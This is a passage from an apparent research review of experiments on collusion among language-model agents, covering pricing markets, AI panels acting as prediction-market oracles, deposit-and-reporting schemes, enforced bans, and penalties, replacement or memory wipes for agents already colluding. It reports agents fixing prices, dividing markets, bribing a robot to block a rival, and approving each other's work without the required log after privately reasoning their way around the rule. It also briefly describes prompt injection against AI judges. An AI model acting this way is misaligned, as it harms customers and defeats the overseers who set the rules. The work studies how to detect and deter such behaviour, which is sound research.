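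The gap between leader and follower lasted because the leader rarely cut its price in response. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. This pattern resembles economic models of price leadership in which outsiders earn more than the cartel. But the larger DeepSeek-R1 model in the other study led its market and then undercut its follower, so profit depends on which seller ends up with the slightly lower price rather than on which one leads.

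### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The sellers in Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs mostly had different goals, data or kinds of algorithm, whereas Lee's sellers all had the same goal and data and ran on language models. Keppo and colleagues' closest test to mixing providers paired models with 32 and 14 billion weights, which lowered the price by only about 1%. *Institutional AI*, which had pairs of models choose quantities instead of prices, also found roughly similar collusion in mixed and matched pairs. All three studies suggest that using different language models is usually not enough on its own to stop collusion.

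The theory of price wars would predict this, but it may not explain why the prices set by Lee's agents stay high, since those agents rarely retaliated. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for retaliation in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's response with its behaviour in the original. Q-learning programs responded with price cuts 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs.

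Many of the other models seemed to follow fixed habits. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which doesn't change the best strategy, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven tests. Gemini's fixed opening price of 3.00 looks like a similar habit. If habits keep prices high, the effect of mixing two models depends on which habits each one has. An instruction to care only about today's profit, or a missing column of data, can change what an agent tries to do regardless of its habits.

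The choice of model can also matter more than whether models are mixed. Four copies of DeepSeek-R1 in Keppo and colleagues' market had a collusion index of about 0.57, while four copies of DeepSeek Flash in Lee's market had an index of 0.24. Both markets used the same demand formula, but the prompts, length of the price history and amount of reasoning differed.

### A second provider or a second kind of algorithm

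Suppose a marketplace supplies four sellers with pricing agents that all run on the same model. The operator could try to lower prices by switching two of the sellers to another provider's model or to a different kind of algorithm.

Lee's results give no general reason to expect a second provider to reduce collusion. If all four sellers ran on Claude, adding DeepSeek would cut the index from 0.79 to 0.33, but adding Gemini would raise it to 0.92. If all four ran on DeepSeek, adding either Claude or Gemini would raise it. Adding GPT to any of the other three models would lower the index, but prices would seldom settle and sellers would sometimes price below cost. The operator would have to test each pair in its own market and retest it whenever a provider replaced its model.

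The case for adding a second kind of algorithm is stronger, since neither version of the Q-learning program settled into collusion with the language model. But that result covers only one learning method and markets with two sellers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested more algorithms in a more competitive market, where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. Each unit cost 0.10, and nobody would pay more than 0.36.

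In one version of the experiment, a language model saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing every 25 rounds. It earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 rounds. It did so by undercutting them while they were still learning, so customers kept most of the benefit. The operator might like this outcome, but the sellers using the learning algorithms would have good reason to ask to switch back to the language model.

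Against a simpler program, prices rose instead. The program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without a sale. A language model that could see the program's prices began matching them in the third round. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price. Both reached the maximum price of 0.36 in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows how an algorithm that differs completely from a language model can still be easy to lead to higher prices.

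A better candidate is an algorithm that uses its rival's prices to work out what every possible price would have earned. Bichler and colleagues tested one such algorithm, coin betting, against the same type of language model. Coin betting stayed one or two steps below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. A seller would choose this algorithm willingly, and customers would gain too. But the seller has to know how demand depends on prices, and few real sellers do.

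The operator could also keep the same model everywhere but restrict the information it receives. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, hiding the rival's prices from one seller cut the rise in price from 22% to 7%, a larger effect than making one seller myopic. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rival prices from two identical agents, or replacing their detailed history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. However, results varied widely across the five runs of each treatment.

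Restricting data worked less well when the two agents already differed in how they received their history and stated their prices. When both agents could see each other's prices, the lower price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds, almost the maximum. When one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the average fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive range of 0.10 to about 0.13. The agent without the data could tell from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. These were again single runs. In the GPT-5-mini check, prices also stayed high after one agent lost its data.

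### How far these results reach

Lee used the cheapest models with little or no reasoning, and a single prompt. More capable agents might notice that a price of 3.00 drives customers away, which would change the results for GPT and for some Gemini markets, but they wouldn't necessarily compete harder. Bichler and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra for two sellers that received their price history in different forms. Without reasoning, both sellers charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit. With a medium level of reasoning, the price stayed close to the maximum, but one seller took 96% of the profit. Each result comes from one run.

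Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model, but most of their markets, including all the mixed ones, had only two sellers. One myopic seller among ten might have much less influence than one among two, or it might start a price war that the other nine have to join. Keppo and colleagues also ended a run after 100 calm rounds, so they may have missed later changes. Lee continued every run to round 200 because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late changes in some markets.

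Both studies are about prices, and neither asked agents to report a fact, so their results don't carry over directly to an oracle. Making one reporter myopic may achieve little there, since a false majority can last without patient members, and a commit-and-reveal vote already hides the other reporters' answers. The studies also don't show whether a second provider or a second kind of algorithm would make a false report less likely.

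## Experiments with panels of AI models as oracles

The pricing experiments leave open whether a mixed group of reporters would give fewer false answers. Kota tested this on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market whose own staff decide the outcomes. Kota used only markets that closed in May 2025 or later, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training.

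For each question, a search engine supplied up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the outcome was settled. Three models from different developers received the same sources, and each returned a yes or no, its reasons, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Two were DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The third came from OpenAI, but Kota calls it GPT-5 nano when describing the method and GPT-4o in the results tables.

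| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.11% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%.

The majority vote got six more questions right than DeepSeek alone, and the weighted vote got twelve more. Even the gain of twelve could easily be luck. Kota calls it statistically significant, but the published tests only compare the voting methods with one another. The questions also cover just 703 separate markets, because one market can include the same question about several companies or candidates.

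### Why three models were barely better than one

Suppose each of three models is wrong on 18% of questions and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when all three are wrong or when exactly two are:

0.18³ + 3 × 0.18² × 0.82 = 0.006 + 0.080 = 0.086

The panel would then be right about 91% of the time. Kota's panel fell more than eight percentage points short of that.

The models' errors were far from independent. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation was 0.53 between OpenAI's model and Llama, 0.58 between OpenAI's model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama.

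Kota's figures imply that all three models were wrong together on 114 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced about seven such cases. These 114 make up more than half of the 203 questions that the majority vote got wrong, and no method of counting votes could have corrected them, because the models were unanimous.

A standard formula predicts how much a given correlation costs. It assumes that some questions are harder than others for every model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies it to juries that run on a single model, and it gives these results for a panel of three:

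| Error correlation | Majority wrong, if each model errs on 18% | All three wrong, if each errs on 18% | Majority wrong, if each errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 17.1% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% |

The average correlation in Kota's panel was 0.6. The formula's predictions for that row, 17.1% and 9.6%, match the observed results to one decimal place. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but the last column suggests that if their errors were as correlated as these, a panel of three would still be little better than one of its members.

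Kota's examples suggest where the shared errors come from. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so the models again answered "no". In both cases they treated missing evidence as evidence that the event hadn't happened. Kota required a yes or no, so they could not answer that the sources were insufficient.

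Part of the correlation therefore comes from the shared sources, not from similarity between the models. Kota gave every model the same evidence to compare their reasoning. The experiment tests diversity of model and developer, but not of information. Models that searched separately might share fewer errors.

### What discussion changed

In a second version of the experiment, each model answered and then read the other two models' answers and reasons, with the models' names removed. It could revise its answer only if it found a specific mistake or evidence it had overlooked. The final vote was right on 76% of questions, fewer than any of the models had managed alone in the first version. Kota's explanation is that confident but mistaken answers led other models to abandon correct ones.

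This did happen, but too rarely to account for the drop. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Working backwards from the final results gives an accuracy of only 75% to 76% before the models read anything from one another, compared with 81% to 82% in the first version.

Something other than discussion must have caused most of the difference. Kota describes the opening round as identical in the two versions, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The prompt for the discussion version told the models to answer "based only on the evidence provided", which may have led to more wrong "no" answers when the sources were incomplete.

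The experiment does show that discussion failed to help. On the questions where the models first disagreed, the final answer was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI's model, whose errors had the least in common with the others', lost the most accuracy, abandoning 26 right answers and correcting 16 wrong ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains, also cites research in which debate between agents lowered their accuracy. In a real oracle, discussion would also give reporters a way to collude.

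### When to refer a question to people

The panel was more useful for identifying doubtful questions than for answering them. Kota sorted the independent answers by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| The three answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
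| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

An oracle could automatically settle the first group, which is 47% of the questions, and refer the rest to people. The automatic answers would include 12 errors. The whole system would be right 99% of the time if people answered all the other questions correctly, and about 96% of the time if they answered 95% of them correctly.

Either result would be much better than the panel's 83%, but people would have to handle more than half of the questions. Polymarket's users dispute only about 1% of proposals, by Nechepurenko's count.

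Choosing more varied models might improve this kind of referral. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for the differences between their members with panels of equally capable models. The varied panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and left 5.5 more unanswered. This trade-off should suit an oracle that can refer unanswered questions to people, because a wrong payout is usually worse than a delay.

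### Single-model trials by Chainlink and UMA

Two oracle companies have published results for systems that give one answer without a panel. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a test of GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The system rewrote each question to make its dates explicit, collected full web pages and then extracted an answer. By Chainlink's count, it was right on 89.3% of the outcomes overall, with rates of 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. It had trouble with the order of events and with counting, such as how often someone had posted about a subject in a given month.

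These figures may overstate performance. Each market had attracted more than $100,000 in trading, so the events were probably well reported. Kota also points out that Chainlink didn't exclude questions whose answers GPT-4o might have seen in training.

UMA (2025) ran its Optimistic Truth Bot on more than 3,000 markets alongside the human proposers, without submitting its answers to the oracle. The bot sends questions about prices and sports scores to a program that looks up the data directly, and other questions to an AI search service. It can also answer that it is too early to tell. UMA gives these results:

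| Markets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | About 78% |
| Those that ended in a clear yes or no | 95% |
| Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| How often a speaker says a certain word, excluding cases where it was too early to tell | 72% |

UMA attributes most of the gap between 78% and 95% to the bot's caution about answering too early. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that an earlier prototype reached only about 60%.

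UMA compares the bot with people, who it says reach 98.2%. That figure is the share of proposals that nobody disputed, though Allen and colleagues repeat it as the accuracy of human answers. It would equal their accuracy only if people disputed every wrong answer and no right ones.

The bot also had help from the people it was compared with. According to a later description by UMA (2025), it started work only after a human had proposed an answer. A checking program then rejected the bot's answer if the market price implied at least an 85% chance that the opposite was true. This check catches mistakes, but it also lets a trader affect the result by moving the price. The bot therefore lacks the independence from bets that Gensyn's voting threshold relies on.

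Neither company's trial shows what a panel would add. Chainlink suggests that several models working from different sources could make answers more reliable, but doubts that consensus alone would remove their biases, because newer models increasingly share training data. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes a prediction market already in use in which AI settles the bets. There too, a single model decides, and the market's creator chooses that model from a list.

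### Questions that users disputed on UMA

Most of the questions in those trials were probably never controversial. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) instead selected 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and UMA had since settled. Five models with web search each answered every question three times, and the researchers took each model's majority answer. They instructed the models to use only information from before UMA's decision.

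| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71% | 86% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the better models can closely reproduce UMA's decisions. But the models were scored by whether they agreed with UMA, so if a few large token holders had pushed through a false answer, a model that gave the true one would have counted as wrong.

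Some of the questions may also never have reached a vote, because a vote requires a second dispute. In the typical history that Wen and colleagues give, a proposed answer is disputed, a second proposal is made, and the question is resolved without a vote. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes are about proposals made too early. The answer to such a question may be obvious by the time of the second proposal. The models may also have found later reports, because an instruction not to use them doesn't remove them from the search results.

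On 36% of the questions, GPT-4o did not give the same answer in all three runs. This inconsistency would be a weakness in an oracle even if the majority answers were good, because someone who could rerun the model in private could sometimes get the answer they preferred and submit it.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a question's wording and dates whether it would be disputed. On equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. An oracle therefore can't rely on these models to identify disputed questions in advance. Kota's method does better because it refers questions only after checking whether the models agree.

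### Larger panels and stronger models

Adding members to a panel helps less and less when their errors are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between models is 0.6, three models are worth about 1.4 independent votes, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine different models judging other models' answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Copies of one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes*, increasing the number of jurors running on the same small model from one to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

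A large panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. An operator could use the best model alone if it knew in advance which one that was. In Kota's experiment, the best model for elections was right 95% of the time and the panel 91%. In politics, the panel was right 79% of the time, and no single model exceeded 76%.

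A panel should do better on questions with many possible answers than on yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the wrong votes scatter over many answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. But in the Colombian results, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which suggests that wrong votes may not scatter much even when there are several options.

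The oracle trials used models released in 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but they may have more of those errors in common. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 models in which errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

All these trials measured honest mistakes. None of the models had placed a bet or could earn anything by lying, so they had no reason to collude. Nobody tried to deceive or bribe them either. A mixed panel may make fewer mistakes than one model without being any harder to corrupt.

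An attacker could bet on questions that the panel tends to get wrong, as with a single fixed model. If the panel's members answer "no" whenever evidence is missing, these questions would include ones about events with little news coverage. A panel protects against this only if at least some of its members don't default to "no", and in Kota's examples all three did.

A separate problem is that one party might control the panel. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that once a majority of the AI judges on a panel are corrupted, no way of combining their scores can reliably recover the truth. Using models from different developers doesn't prevent a corrupted majority if one party can control them, so diversity of operators and hosts matters more here than diversity of models. In Kota's experiment, a single company, Together AI, hosted both DeepSeek and Llama. If the panel had been a working oracle, anyone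 who broke into that company's systems could have controlled two of the three votes.

There is some evidence that mixed panels resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, such as an order to approve whatever it is judging. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models make AI judges more robust to this attack. Wording that tricks one model may well fail on another. But a convincing false news report doesn't depend on the quirks of any one model, so every model that trusts the source is likely to believe it.

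### Shared evidence as a common weak point

A panel can correct mistakes in reading the evidence, but not mistakes in the evidence. If the sources are misleading on 5% of questions and every model reads them perfectly, the panel will be wrong on 5% of questions, however many members it has. Gensyn mentions a market on the temperature in Paris that depended on a single airport sensor, whose readings contradicted every other weather source in the city.

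Letting each model search for itself would help only if the searches led to independent sources. Two search engines can return the same false page, and twenty news sites may have copied one agency's report. A model can't easily judge from the pages alone how many separate origins the evidence has.

Kota proposes testing this by adding false documents to the evidence and measuring how far accuracy falls. If a false document misled only two of the three models, the vote would be split and the referral rule would send the question to a person. But if it misled all three, their answer could be unanimous and confident, in which case the oracle would settle the question automatically.

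## Experiments on deposits, penalties and replacing agents

The models on those panels had nothing to gain by lying and faced no penalty for it. Other researchers have given language models both a reason to collude and a penalty for doing it. Agents told in advance about a large enough penalty mostly stayed honest, but agents that had already begun colluding were much harder to stop.

### A deposit and a reward for reporting

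*Breaking the Secret* proposes a scheme for robots that share a workplace and take their decisions from language models. It works as follows:

1. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves.
2. An agent that knows of a plan to collude can report it before the plan does any damage. It names the colluders and pays a second deposit of the same size.
3. The system's manager watches the accused agents. If they behave as the report predicted, they lose their honesty deposits and the reporter collects the money. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit.
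4. Only the first valid report earns a reward.

Colluders could discourage reports by making each member put up collateral that they would lose for reporting the group. The scheme therefore hides the reporter's identity. The reporter uses a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed the report without revealing who, and a smart contract pays the reward to an address that the reporter uses only once.

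In the simulation, ten agents choose among tasks that pay 100 each, and an honest agent earns about 7,000 in a run. Both deposits are 1,000. Suppose two agents could each earn an extra 500 by keeping good tasks from the others. (The 500 is a made-up figure.) One agent's earnings would then be:

| What the agent does | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 7,000 |
| Colludes, and nobody reports it | 7,500 |
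| Colludes, and its partner reports it | 6,500 |
| Reports its partner and otherwise works honestly | 8,000 |
| Falsely accuses an honest agent | 6,000 |

An agent profits from collusion only if its partner doesn't report it, and the partner earns more by reporting. In a group of five, the reporter would collect the other four members' deposits, so collusion should be harder to sustain in larger groups.

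*Breaking the Secret* also derives a deposit that should always be large enough. With *n* colluders and a deposit of *D*, a reporter collects (*n* − 1) × *D*. The worst case is two colluders who take every task and split the income, so the deposit must be at least half the value of all the tasks. With 1,000 tasks at 100 each, that is 50,000, or fifty times the deposit in the simulation. The formula is stricter than necessary, because two agents could rarely take every task and a reporter still earns its honest income. But the proof doesn't cover the deposits the researchers tested, so their results show how models react to a deposit and don't confirm the theory.

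### How the models responded to the deposit

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With no deposit, all three colluded every time. The deposit needed to stop them depended on the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of 0, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At 0.5, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only when the deposit reached 2,500. At 1, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring the collusion rates of all three models close to zero. The researchers recommend a deposit of at least 2,000.

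They also removed parts of the scheme one at a time:

| Part removed | Model and deposit | Collusion with the full scheme | Collusion without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting | ChatGPT, 500 | 53% | 67% |
| Anonymity | DeepSeek, 1,000 | 63% | 85% |

Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at the highest deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. The researchers conclude that punishment alone can't deter collusion in the long run. The rate could be high because nobody has a reason to report collusion, so even a large deposit is seldom at risk. That doesn't explain why the rate would rise with the deposit, and the rise may be due to chance.

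In a test with real machines, two robot arms competed to pick up two red blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car began taking bids from both. With the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report others.

### Weak points in the reporting scheme

False accusations may be a bigger problem than *Breaking the Secret* suggests. It argues that a large enough deposit makes them unprofitable, but the reward comes from the accused agents' deposits, so it grows in proportion to what a false accuser risks. If the manager wrongly accepts a false report with probability *p*, an agent that accuses *k* others gains *k* × *D* with probability *p* and loses its own deposit, *D*, otherwise. The deposit cancels out, so only accurate checking by the manager protects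 honest agents. Lying is profitable on average whenever *p* is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50% for an agent that accuses one other and 20% for one that accuses four.

Anonymity also protects a reporter less from its fellow colluders than from outsiders. With ten possible signers, an outsider has a 10% chance of guessing who reported. But if only the colluders knew of the plan, each of them can rule out itself and everyone outside the group. In a group of two, the partner therefore knows who reported, and in a group of five, each of the other members has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. Colluders could also agree to destroy everyone's collateral after any report, which would punish the reporter without identifying it.

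The scheme assumes that the manager is honest, that each agent acts for itself and that agents respond to payoffs. An operator that runs both colluders has no reason to let one report the other, since the reward would only move between its own accounts. Most oracles also have no trusted manager to judge whether a report of collusion is true, so they settle disputes by a vote, which the colluders may control.

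### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* compared enforcement with a simple instruction. In its market, language models decide how much two firms make of each of two goods. A good's price falls as the firms make more of it. One firm makes good A for $40 a unit and good B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each makes only one good.

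The experiment's market follows that of Lin and colleagues, whose demand formula gives the gain from dividing the market. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each can make 60 units of its cheaper good alone and earn $1,800.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of conditions:

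- **No rule.** The prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that broke the rule.
- **An enforced rule.** A program checked the firms' output every round. It first warned a suspected firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspended it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by making both goods again. Each prompt showed the status of both firms.

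The study scores collusion from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means severe collusion, which includes any run where a firm makes more than about five times as much of one good as of the other.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The small difference between no rule and the written ban could easily be due to chance, but the enforced rule made a large difference. Even its lowest fine would take $630 from a profit of $1,800, while a firm gains only $356 by dividing the market. By the same reasoning as the stake formula, this fine removes the profit from collusion if it applies in at least 57% of rounds.

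The threat alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, but it suspended firms only 12 times.

The fines may not fully explain the lower collusion scores. The notices under the enforced rule also told firms to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying directly lowers the score. A test with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from the fines.

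A lower score also doesn't guarantee lower prices. If both firms made 27.5 units of each good, the score would be 0 because neither firm specialises. But customers would pay $72.50 instead of $63.33, and each firm would earn about $1,513, slightly more than by competing. One of the program's checks is for firms whose output stays too similar, and it might catch this. Profits did fall by 16% under the enforced rule, but that figure includes the fines.

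### Enforcement in mixed pairs

Three of the six pairings in *Institutional AI* combined models from different providers. Their average scores were:

| Models | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
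| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without a rule, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the matched pairs 2.98, so mixing providers did not reduce collusion here. Under the enforced rule, both groups averaged about 1.8, and enforcement worked on every pairing. The written ban seemed to help with two Grok firms and to make matters worse with two GPT-5 Mini firms, although each figure comes from only 15 runs.

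### When a prompt is enough

Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model whose collusion score rose under the written ban, did respond to a prompt against collusion in their pricing market. The task may explain the difference. An agent can easily recognise a price far above cost as what a rule forbids. Dividing a market is harder to recognise, since a firm that makes only its cheaper good may seem to be running its business sensibly. The ban in *Institutional AI* also told each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and collusion does that.

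Only one study, Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), has tested a warning and a penalty side by side in a pricing market. It used two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the market used by Fish and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47. The sellers were prompted not to do anything that would undermine their profits. Garra's collusion index is based on prices rather than profits, and measures how far they have risen from the competitive level toward the monopoly level.

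| Measure | Average price | Collusion index (by price) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden penalty reduced a seller's profit, and it grew with how much and how long the seller had overcharged. The agents saw only the lower profit. Nothing in their notes showed that they suspected a penalty, yet they moved their prices close to the competitive level. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of their profit on average.

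Adding a third seller lowered prices most, but an extra seller increases competition anyway. The two language models charged less than the competitive price in that market, which is about 1.38.

Garra ran each version only seven times, so the exact ranking is uncertain. There was also little room to lower prices when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. Those agents already charged 1.40, below the competitive price, and charged slightly more under both the warning and the penalty. To copy the hidden penalty, a regulator would also need to know the competitive price, which is hard to calculate in a real market.

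Prompts against collusion are easy to add and sometimes work. The ban in the wiki game worked for several models. But an operator can't assume a ban that works on one model or task will work on another.

### Penalties after collusion has formed

In all these experiments, the rule or penalty was in place from the start. Cahyono instead began with agents that were already colluding in the joint-task game, approving each other's work without the complete log that the rule requires. The study used 15 pairs of agents for each of three models. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed from it several times, making a different change each time.

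The table shows how often both agents went on accepting:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards end without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards end, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

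Most pairs kept colluding after they read that their rewards had ended, while pairs that had never been rewarded never colluded. Both groups now had the same incentives, so their history must explain the difference. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, and then accepted.

The weak effect of the penalty has a simpler explanation. The penalty cancelled the 10 points an agent earned for accepting correct work, so accepting that work earned nothing, the same as rejecting it. Following the rule therefore left an agent better off only when its partner had made a mistake. If partners are right 87% of the time, as in the runs of Luo and colleagues, following the rule is better by only 2.6 points per episode on average, and the agents had only four episodes to notice the difference.

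When the audit message explained the penalty by naming the violation, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in all 15 histories. The other two models mostly continued to collude.

These results look very different from those of *Breaking the Secret*, where a large enough deposit brought collusion close to zero. Timing is one likely reason. The agents in *Breaking the Secret* weighed the deposit before they had any record of successful collusion, while Cahyono's agents could look back on episodes in which accepting had benefited them. But the agents in *Breaking the Secret* also knew the rules, could lose much more than they gained, and could earn money by reporting a partner. Isolating the effect of timing would require applying the same penalty, in the same game, to new pairs and to pairs that were already colluding.

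The task also matters. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to one in 25 episodes once the agents learned that rewards had ended. The audit message worked about as well.

### Replacing one of the colluders

A manager who discovers collusion might replace one of the agents. Cahyono tested this by replacing one of the two agents with a new one that had no memory.

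Replacing one agent in a colluding pair stopped the collusion if rewards had also ended, because the new agent always followed the rule. The remaining colluder still accepted work without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna about the replacement made no difference.

If rewards continued, the newcomer usually learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Choosing a newcomer from another provider didn't prevent this. Across the six combinations, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

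| Remaining colluder | Newcomer | Collusion returned | Collusion formed between two new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The newcomer's own tendencies affected whether collusion returned more than whether it differed from its partner. DeepSeek readily accepts collusion even in a new pair, so collusion returned more often when a GPT-6-Luna colluder was paired with DeepSeek than with another copy of GPT-6-Luna. With a Gemini colluder, collusion returned about as often with DeepSeek as with another copy of Gemini, or slightly more often.

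By contrast, Q-learning pricing programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival because each has learned to respond to one particular partner, according to earlier work that Cahyono cites. The language models had learned a more general belief, that a summary was good enough evidence, and they could apply it with any partner.

### Wiping memory and fixing the rule

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every pair, but a partial wipe often failed. When Cahyono deleted only the record of past chats, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini's collusion rate fell to 45% and DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. Deleting the agents' private notes had little effect on any of them. Most agents had first persuaded themselves to relax the rule in those notes, but by the time Cahyono deleted them, the same idea also appeared in the chats and in the agents' stated reasons for their verdicts.

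A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs tested a gentler method than a complete reset. After the rewards ended, each agent remembered only its last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and no agent accepted from the fifth episode onwards. An operator could limit memory this way, but the agents would also forget useful experience.

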